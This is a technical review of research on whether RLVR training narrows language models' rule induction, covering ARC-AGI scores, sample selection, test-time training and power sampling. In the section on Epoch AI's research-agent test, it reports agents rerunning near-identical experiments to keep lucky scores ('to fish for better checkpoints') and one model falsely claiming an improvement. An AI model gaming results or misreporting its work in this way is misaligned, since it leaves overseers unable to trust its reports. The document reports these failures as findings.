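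Training favours methods that suit the training problems, since nothing else earns reward. How much this matters depends on how specialised those methods are. Testing a proposed rule against every example helps on nearly any induction task, whereas setting up an equation helps on far fewer. More varied training problems should favour more general methods. Pang and Wang's model, for instance, used derivation more often on harder tests after they changed the mix of training tasks.

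The evidence that a model carries its favoured methods over to new tasks is mixed. The preference for Alice in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment spread to prompts not included in training, and Nguyen and colleagues' model stopped writing code on science problems where code had worked better. But Pang and Wang's model failed in the opposite way. When the outputs became longer, it dropped a good method it had learned, although the method still applied. A model that can recognise which method each task needs would avoid both failures.

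The hardest premise to establish is that the needed rule lost probability during training, because this requires knowing what the base model could do. Yang's locked problems meet this condition, at least where further sampling confirmed them, because the base model had solved them before training. Many of the instructions that Wei and colleagues' models stopped following within 32 attempts may meet it for the same reason. If the base model had no realistic chance of proposing the rule, RLVR could not have made it much less likely.

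Training can make a model less likely to propose a rule but more likely to use it successfully when it does. Suppose a model starts on the right approach in 10% of attempts before training and 2% after, but its chance of completing that approach rises from 5% to 50%. Its overall success rate doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. Zhou and Li measured changes in both directions in Countdown, so starting on an approach less often does not by itself show that the model will solve fewer problems.

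### Direct comparisons

Few experiments compare a base model with its RLVR-trained version on rule induction, and the closest ones do not show the predicted harm. Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on one-dimensional grid puzzles, which are simplified ARC puzzles where the solver has to find the rule that turns one row of cells into another. ProRL solved more of them than its base model did, but it had trained on data from the same puzzle collection, so the result does not show how it would do on an unfamiliar task.

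Ma and Anand's models also had to infer a transformation from example grids, and GRPO added little to what they had learned from fine-tuning. The experiment again tested the models on the kind of task they had practised.

The brittleness argument concerns a different case, such as a model trained on mathematics that then has to infer rules about grids. To test it directly, researchers could give that model and its base model the same puzzles, written in a small rule language so that a program could list every rule that fits the examples. They could then count how often each model proposes the intended rule, proposes another rule that fits, or repeats one that the examples contradict. Briefly fine-tuning both models on the answer format would keep the base model's formatting errors from distorting the result.

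### Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Commercial models give indirect evidence. ARC-AGI-2 consists of harder grid puzzles in the same format. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *Results* leaderboard now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with turn-based games that come without instructions. The solver has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with people. Early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

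That score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories. The table combines the leaderboard with standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

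| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Changing the harness leaves the model's weights alone, so narrowing cannot explain the gaps between the last two columns. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case, a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history, so most of the shortfall in its original score was not damage from RLVR.

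In interactive games, the solver can also choose what to observe next, which can narrow down the possible rules faster than fixed examples do. If each action rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten actions reduce 1,000 rules to about one. This works only if the right rule is among the candidates, so efficient play is some evidence that a model proposes good ones. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it succeeded.

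OpenAI and Anthropic both use RLVR, so these results rule out the claim that RLVR in general leaves models unable to infer unfamiliar rules. They are much weaker evidence about whether RLVR narrowed these particular models, because the leaderboard covers finished products without matching scores for their base models, and developers may have trained on similar puzzles. The games also have fixed mechanics and definite goals, a limit that ARC Prize acknowledges. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

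### Inventing a training method

Research has a much larger hypothesis space than a grid puzzle, and testing one hypothesis can take hours of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. It then compared their gains with the gain from a recent method invented by humans that neither model had seen.

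That invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is an alternative to ordinary RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a verifier reduces each attempt to one number, even when the environment also provides an explanation, such as an error message. SDPO shows the model this feedback, then trains the model to match the resulting predictions without seeing the feedback. This gives a signal for every token without a stronger teacher.

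Neither agent found anything comparable. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

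A narrowed model might fail in this way, because it would keep returning to familiar methods and never propose the unusual one. But at least three other causes would produce the same low score. They differ in what should fix them:

| Possible cause | What should help | What Epoch's test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing by RLVR | Proposals from the base model or an earlier checkpoint | Nothing, since Epoch tested only finished models |
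| Missing knowledge | Supplying the method | Models with access to the method still fell short |
| Limited budget | More computing time | Unclear, since both agents had the same budget |
| Poor experimentation | Better choice and reporting of experiments | Both agents spent runs on exploiting noise |

The second row comes from newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the result did not match the original. Models that already had the right hypothesis could not fully make it work, so proposing it was not the only obstacle.

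The clearest evidence is for poor experimentation. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Selecting runs that scored well by luck can discard a good idea and keep a useless one, however varied the original proposals were.

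Another study of research agents found a failure that looks more like narrowing. R&D World reports that agents given six days and $3,000 each could review literature, write code and run experiments, but repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgment among the current limitations of such agents. An agent might stick with a weak idea because it has no better one, or because it has a better one but misjudges it. To tell which, researchers would have to look at the ideas the agent considered and rejected, and at the ideas its base model proposes in the same situation.

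Agents do much better when they can measure progress quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The agents could search the literature, and each training run took about 30 minutes and was scored on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. These tasks also had a very large number of possible methods, but the agents could test one idea after another against a clear target, so they did not have to propose the best one first.

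## Choosing among samples with a check or a vote

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could try one training method after another because benchmarks scored each attempt. Inference-time selection works in a similar way, and its result is right only if both the proposing and the choosing succeed:

P(right answer) = P(a right candidate appears) × P(the selector picks it, given that it appears)

RLVR lowers the first factor when it makes a needed approach rarer. Drawing more samples can raise that factor again, but it does not improve the selector.

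### What selectors need to know

The common methods differ mainly in the information they need:

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a verifier | Submits a candidate that passes a program's check | A program that recognises right answers |
| Majority vote | Submits the most common answer | Answers that a program can compare |
| Learned judge | Submits the candidate that another model rates highest | A model that can assess candidates |
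| Filter by examples | Discards every rule that gets a given example wrong | Examples, and rules that a program can run |
| Refinement | Sends the best candidates back to the model with their errors | Feedback on errors, and further model calls |

A judge can compare essays or plans, for which no exact check exists, but it makes mistakes. Refinement creates new candidates, so it can raise the first factor as well as the second.

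Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, estimated how much each factor limits a small system. They used DeepSeek V3.2 without its thinking mode on 400 public puzzles. Five agents wrote notes on the patterns in each puzzle, and five others turned the notes into Python programs. A selector ranked the programs by how many examples they reproduced and merged those that gave the same test output. It then submitted the top two, since ARC accepts two answers.

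The system solved 57.5% of the puzzles at $0.25 each, while a single direct attempt solved 15.5% at $0.002 each. When at least one of the five candidates was right, the selector picked a right one about 95% of the time. This implies that it missed an available right answer on about 3% of the puzzles, and that about 40% had no right candidate. Selection was fairly easy here because usually either most of the five candidates were right or none were.

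A second version let the program writers request new notes when their rules failed. It solved 67.25% of the puzzles at $0.62 per puzzle. The average candidate's success rate rose by 9.8 points, as much as the final score did, so the gain came from better candidates rather than better selection. In the first version, letting the writers revise a failing program without new notes had added only 0.75 points, which could be chance.

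### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.02 and a user draws 100 samples. The probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, and on average two are correct. If the check passes every correct sample and 2% of the wrong ones, about two wrong samples also pass. A user who picks at random from the samples that pass has about a 50% chance of getting a correct one.

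More samples add right and wrong survivors in the same proportion. If p is the success rate per sample and f the share of wrong candidates that pass, the expected share of right candidates among the survivors is

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. The table applies it to several cases.

| Success rate per sample | Samples | Wrong candidates that pass | A right candidate appears | The user picks a right one |
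|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 2% | nearly 100% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.1% | 87% | 84% |
| 0.0002 | 10,000 | 2% | 86% | 1% |
| 0.0002 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 86% | 17% |

In the last two rows, the right candidate is 100 times rarer. Drawing 100 times as many samples restores the chance that it appears, but about 200 wrong candidates then pass the 2% check along with the two right ones. A model that has lost rare solutions therefore needs a stricter check as well as more samples. With a proof checker that never passes a wrong proof, more samples are enough.

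A vote can help when the check is weak, because right candidates tend to give the same answer. If the right answer has probability 0.02 and no wrong answer has more than 0.01, a large enough vote will select the right answer even though 98% of the samples are wrong. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.05, 100 samples contain an average of five copies of it and two of the right answer. Taking more samples then makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

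RLVR can concentrate a model's responses on one wrong answer, which a vote then returns. On the problems where Yang found this, the most common wrong answer made up more than half of the trained models' responses.

### Rules that fit every example and still fail

In one of Moghe and Chin's puzzles, the solver has to draw a border around nested shapes and work out how thick it should be. One rule sets the thickness to the side of the innermost shape if that shape is a square, or to one less than its shorter side if it is a rectangle. Another rule uses the larger of a gap in the grid and the difference between two colour numbers, with an exception for single cells. Both rules give the right thickness in all five examples, but on the test grid the first gives 4, which is correct, and the second gives 5.

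All five programs in the first version used the second rule and passed the filter, so a vote among them would have been unanimous. In the second version, four programs repeated the mistake, but the writer of the fifth asked for new notes on the shapes and found the right rule. The selector merged the four identical predictions into one candidate, which left the second submission for the right answer. If only one submission had been allowed, the examples would not have favoured the right answer.

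Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, measured how often this kind of failure happens on ARC-AGI-2. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, answer each of 172 public test inputs twice and then write a Python program for the rule it had used. Of the 344 programs, 98 reproduced every example, but 22 of those 98 gave the wrong output on the test input.

If every program that failed an example was also wrong on the test, about 8% of the wrong programs passed the filter, four times the rate in the worked example. Still, 78% of the programs that passed were right, because the model wrote a right program in about 22% of attempts. The filter would be much less reliable for a rule that the model proposes once in 1,000 attempts.

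Programs also helped in the contest setting, where a solver has twelve hours on four graphics processors and no internet access. Adding a program after each answer raised the score on hidden puzzles from 33.61% to 37.22% from one version of the system to the next. An earlier version requested the program separately, which meant processing the long reasoning again, and its score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%. A check can therefore lower the score if it uses time that the model needs for other puzzles.

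### Searching with feedback

Sampling thousands of candidates produces more right answers, but also more wrong ones that the selector must reject. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested this on the 400 public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They compared one attempt with 6,000 independent programs, and with 3,000 programs followed by 3,000 refinements. For each refinement, they gave the model a program and its outputs on the examples. The search favoured programs that fitted more examples but also tried some less promising ones.

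| Model | One attempt | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples and 3,000 refinements | After SOAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Refinement beat independent sampling for every model with the same number of attempts, and it more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score. That model's progress still levelled off after about 5,200 attempts, so feedback did not remove the limit set by what the model could generate.

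The selector groups programs by the grid they produce for the test input, scores each grid by summing its programs' accuracies on the examples, and submits the top two grids. Many programs that fit only some of the examples can therefore outscore a few that fit them all. For example, a grid produced by five programs that each fit half the examples scores 2.5, while a grid produced by two programs that fit every example scores 2. In the experiments on training puzzles, the vote solved on average 9.5 percentage points fewer puzzles than a perfect selector would have. Moghe and Chin's selector came closer to a perfect one, but it chose among only five candidates.

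SOAR, the full method, also trains the model on its own searches. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves another puzzle, the one whose outputs are whatever the program produces. SOAR relabels failed programs as solutions to these other puzzles and fine-tunes the model on them along with the successful programs. On puzzles the model had solved, its programs became steadily less varied over the rounds. On unsolved puzzles, variety dropped after the first round and then held steady, which Pourcel and colleagues think may be due to the relabelling.

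Jeremy Berman's systems also refine their best candidates, with far fewer attempts. The first evolved Python functions and reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. According to Moghe and Chin, it used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and cost about $29 per puzzle. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the second, which evolves instructions in plain English. Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions, and other copies of the model apply them to the examples. If none is perfect, the system revises the five best separately. If that fails too, it puts the five highest-scoring sets into a single prompt to produce five more.

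With at most 40 candidates per puzzle, this system reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per puzzle. Berman switched to English because many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too complicated to write as clean Python. The switch weakened the check, because a Python function gives the same output every time, whereas a model can misapply correct instructions or fill the gaps in vague ones. Berman's Python and English systems also used different models, so their scores do not show how much the change of language contributed.

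### Checking a model of a game

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to collect its own examples by playing. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes a world model, a Python program that predicts how the game responds to each action. A verifier replays the recorded moves through the program and compares its predictions with what happened. The agent then uses the program to plan its next moves. While the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each prediction with the real game and stops at the first difference.

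The agent averaged 58.12% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, solving 15 of them completely, and 41.29% with GPT-5.4, solving eight.

Passing the replay shows only that the program agrees with the moves made so far. Suppose an agent has pushed a block across open floor ten times. A program in which blocks always move reproduces all ten pushes, and so does one in which walls stop them. The agent can tell them apart by pushing the block against a wall, but each test uses an action, which can lower the score. Because many programs fit a short history, the agent also has instructions to keep its program simple and to replace special cases with general rules.

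In a follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested which of these parts matter by comparing four versions on the same games. The first kept only written notes about the game, the second also maintained a program, the third added prompts to simplify it, and the fourth added the replay check. All four could run code.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | With simplification | With replay check |
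|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with the replay check scored highest in every row, but using a stronger model or more reasoning often made a larger difference. The replay-check version also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with notes. The check may not account for all of its lead, because each version played each game only once per setting and the replay-check version also received ready-made program templates.

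The check did not prevent the agent from getting stuck. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent with the replay check scored 4.8 at extra-high effort, while the versions with notes and with simplification scored 90.6 and 100. In later runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, agents completed every level both with the check (scoring 98.8) and without it (96.0). That model came out after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

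### Which model to sample from

A fair comparison between a base model and its trained version gives both the same amount of computing, because their responses can differ in length. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, the trained model's responses were about twice as long as the base model's, so 100 responses from the trained model used about as many tokens as 200 from the base model.

A mixture can be better than either model alone if they succeed on different problems. Suppose half of the problems are of a familiar kind, which the base model solves with probability 0.005 per try and the trained model with probability 0.1. The base model solves the other half with probability 0.05 and the trained model never does. If responses cost the same, a budget of 100 gives these results:

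| Source of the responses | Familiar problems solved | Other problems solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39% | 99% | 69% |
| Trained model | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 50 from each | 99.6% | 92% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, and they count a problem as solved if any response is right. Choosing an answer from the mixture by vote could do much worse. If the trained model gives the same wrong answer to one of the other problems every time, the pool contains 50 copies of that answer and only two or three right ones. A mixture therefore needs a check that can reject the wrong answers the trained model repeats.

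Mixtures have gained less in practice. Randomly mixing responses from the base and trained models did not help in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Zhou and Li's mixture of two checkpoints found more Countdown solutions, but its single-attempt accuracy fell.

Nguyen and Trinh's results allow a similar comparison on ARC-AGI-2. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own correct responses. Like RLVR, this reinforces responses that pass a check, but it doesn't train on incorrect ones. With one attempt on each of the 172 public inputs, the original model solved 57 and the fine-tuned one 63, using about the same number of tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 29 that the original missed and missed 23 that the original solved, so together they solved 86. Two attempts by the original model at a higher temperature solved 84, so a second attempt by the original model helped almost as much as an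 attempt by the fine-tuned one.

Splitting the computing time between very different models did not help in the contest setting either. The fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B and a small model that writes grids directly scored 40.28% when they shared the twelve hours, while the fine-tuned model alone scored 44.03%. Each figure comes from one run, so a difference this small could be chance.

When Pourcel and colleagues pooled candidates from all five SOAR models, a vote over the pool solved 52% of the test puzzles, compared with 45.5% for the best single model. A perfect selector would have solved 57.25%. But pooling used five times as many attempts per puzzle. None of these experiments compares a base model, its RLVR-trained version and a mixture on unfamiliar rules with equal compute.

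How a solver divides its budget can matter as much as the choice of model. The contest allows Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens per test input. When Nguyen and Trinh gave the original model two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens each, it ran out of time on many puzzles and scored 18.89%. Two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens each scored 26.81%. The 44.03% run started one long attempt on every input before any second attempts, and shortened the limits as the deadline approached. Attempts can also be cut too short. When the original model reached its token limit and had to answer at once, only 14 of 168 answers were right.

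Their best score, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model that could test its program on the examples up to twice before answering. They first removed over 40% of the model's experts, the parts of the network it switches between from token to token, which freed enough memory to run many more attempts at once.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Unlike selecting among samples, test-time training changes the model's probabilities, because it updates the weights on the puzzle's examples. It can therefore make a correct answer common even if the original model would almost never have produced it. It needs the same examples that a filter uses, plus time to train.

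NVARC 4B, the small grid model in Nguyen and Trinh's study, uses this procedure. For each puzzle, the system creates 128 variants of the examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. It trains a small set of additional weights on these variants, searches for likely output grids and then resets the weights for the next puzzle. The system scored 28.96% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, averaged over four runs.

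In another run, the researchers skipped the training and the search, sampled grids from the unchanged model and had Qwen3.8-27B judge which two to submit. This run scored 10.42%, but because all three changes were made at once, it does not show how much each one lowered the score.

Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, combined test-time training with a larger selection step. After training on a puzzle's examples, their model, which has only 200 million parameters, generates about 180 candidate grids. Hand-written rules discard implausible ones, and a scoring function ranks the rest by how well they hold up when the puzzle is rotated or reflected. The system scored 27.08% under the same contest limits, up from 12.08% before its last three reported improvements. Those improvements came from changes to the earlier training and to the order in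 which the model reads a grid's cells, not from a new selector.

SOAR's results separate the effect of test-time training more clearly. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 33.0% after training on programs from all five models' searches. Two rounds of search and training on the test puzzles, without their answers, then raised its score to 36.3%. The other models gained between 3 and 5.5 points. Most of the smallest model's improvement came before test-time training, and partly from the larger models' programs, since it scored only 19.9% when trained on data from its own searches.

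Test-time training shares a weakness with the example filter. In the border puzzle, both rules produce the same outputs on all five examples, so training on those examples rewards them equally. The rule the model applies to the test grid depends on which one it was already more likely to use and on how the variants change the grids. Recolouring, for instance, changes the differences between colour numbers but not the size of a square, so it can expose a rule that relies on those numbers.

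## Choosing responses by the model's own likelihood

Program checks, judges and example filters all use information from outside the model that writes the responses. The probability a base model gives each of its responses can serve as a score without any outside information. Karan and Du (2025) proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling* that using this probability could replace RLVR. If RLVR mainly sharpens the base model's output distribution, then sampling from a sharpened version of that distribution should bring a similar gain without any training.

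Karan and Du target the power distribution, which gives each whole response x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the response's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. The formula doesn't use a reward. They used α = 4, so a response that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

### Why this differs from low temperature

Low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time, without accounting for what each token leads to. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model first either plans, with probability 0.4, or guesses, with probability 0.6. It then answers 4 with probability 0.95 if it planned and 0.55 if it guessed, and otherwise answers 5. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability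 to the power 4, so it corresponds to α = 4.

| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, answer 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, answer 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, answer 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Chance of a right answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

At low temperature, the model guesses even more often, because guessing is the likelier first step. The power distribution instead shifts towards planning, because nearly all of planning's probability is in one response, while guessing's is split between two.

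### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, since rescaling it would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible response. Comparing two responses does not require that sum, and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistical physics, needs only such comparisons. Karan and Du's version works as follows:

1. Extend the draft by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 0.25.
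2. Pick a random position anywhere in the draft, keep the text before it and rewrite the rest at the same temperature.
3. Replace the old draft x with the new draft x′ with probability min(1, (p(x′)/p(x))^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)), where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current draft is x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the response is complete.

The ratio of q values corrects for the fact that low-temperature sampling proposes some drafts more often than others. In the toy example, low-temperature sampling proposes planning only 16% of the time. When the sampler rewrites from the first step, it therefore accepts every move from guessing to planning but only 16% of moves in the other direction. In the long run, the sampler spends 55% of its time on planning, which matches planning's probability under the power distribution.

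Because of this rewriting, the sampler generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, where responses averaged 679 tokens. The multiplier grows in proportion to response length, so with the same block size, responses ten times as long would require about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### The original results

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models. GRPO training used the MATH problems but not HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. All scores are percentages for a single response.

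| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

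Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 for both Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval for all three models. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 63% to 77% of power sampling's gain in every row of the table. The largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points for Phi on HumanEval, is weak evidence about RLVR in general, because GRPO barely helped that model on mathematics and lowered its programming score.

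On MATH-500, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO whenever both had more than one attempt per problem, and its pass@k curve matched the base model's at large k. It therefore improved single-attempt accuracy without the loss of coverage that often follows RLVR. Its responses were more likely under the base model than the base model's ordinary samples, but their likelihoods varied more than those of GRPO's responses, which clustered near the highest likelihoods.

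### A faster approximation

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues showed how to sample from the power distribution one token at a time. The probability of choosing token t next is proportional to

p(t)^α × ζ(t)

where ζ(t) is the sum of p(completion)^α over every way of completing the response after t. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling, and the second corrects it for what comes later. In the toy example, ζ is 0.81 for planning and 0.13 for guessing, which is enough to raise the probability of planning from 0.16 to 0.55.

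Computing the exact sum is infeasible for a real model, but the sum equals the average of p(completion)^(α − 1) over completions sampled from the base model. Ji and colleagues estimate this average from eight short continuations of each of the eight leading candidates. Dividing one noisy estimate by another introduces a bias, so they recompute the result with each continuation left out in turn and use the differences to remove most of the bias.

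The method never rewrites a draft, which saves most of the time Metropolis–Hastings takes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where Metropolis–Hastings was slowest, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. Where the two methods were closest in time, it fell from 0.63 minutes to 0.25 minutes. Accuracy was at least as high in every comparison, and for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval it rose from 62.2% to 75.6%.

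Ji and colleagues also tested a majority vote over 16 ordinary responses, which needs no reward either. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vote scored 78.9% on MATH-500, ahead of both their own method (75.8%) and GRPO (78.5%). The vote did worse than their method in most other comparisons.

### Tests on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's power sampler in October 2026, in the same study as their token-replacement experiments. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. These gains are small compared with those Karan and Du reported, partly because Zhang and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of a low temperature.

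The extra successes were mostly on problems that the model could already solve. Given eight responses per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling had missed only two of the 400.

On AIME, there was no consistent gain:

| Model and test | Temperature 0.6 | Always the top token | Power sampling | RLVR-trained model |
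|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap to the RLVR-trained models is at least 5.8 points in every row. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so choosing responses by likelihood does not penalize it.

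*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) reports that power sampling lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 29.5% to 27.6% on AIME 2024 and from 27.6% to 24.4% on AIME 2025. The paper's implementation may explain part of the drop. At α = 1 the power distribution is the same as the base distribution, yet the sampler scored only 22.4% and 16.0%. Raising α to 4 improved on those two scores.

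Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper is also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, did find gains on AIME after improving the sampler. They point out that random rewriting seldom reconsiders an early decision. If a model chooses its approach 10 tokens into a 1,000-token draft, only about 1% of rewrites start early enough to change it. Their sampler instead starts rewrites where the base model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. In a check on MATH-500, 16 rewrites from such positions gave more varied final answers than rewrites from positions without a rise.

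With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.1% on AIME 2026, compared with 9.5% for random rewriting, 6.4% for low temperature and 4.8% for ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 10.3%, 9.5%, 6.4% and 3.2%, in the same order. Random rewriting beat low temperature for both models, although it had brought no consistent benefit in Zhang and colleagues' test.

In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in Karan and Du's implementation. Each rewrite runs only to the current length of the draft, so once the sampler accepts a draft that ends early, later drafts can't be longer. Their version lets every rewrite run to the full limit and runs several chains at once, each with a different α. The chains regularly swap drafts, so a promising approach found at a low α can move to a chain with a higher α.

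Two Qwen3 models that already scored above 70% on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 gained 2.6 and 0.6 points with the original sampler. Both reached 78.3% with the swapping chains. The larger model scored 75.3% with a single chain given as much computation as the swapping chains, so the swaps seem to help, although the difference is only about two problems.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

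An accurate sampler should behave differently as α changes. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that with realistic amounts of computation, existing samplers mostly keep the likeliest drafts. In Metropolis–Hastings, two long drafts can differ in log-probability by 20 or more. The likelihood factor in the acceptance rule is then at least e^40 at α = 2 and e^80 at α = 4, and either is large enough to almost determine which draft is kept. Over 400 steps, the paper's chains settled on one likely draft and stopped moving to others.

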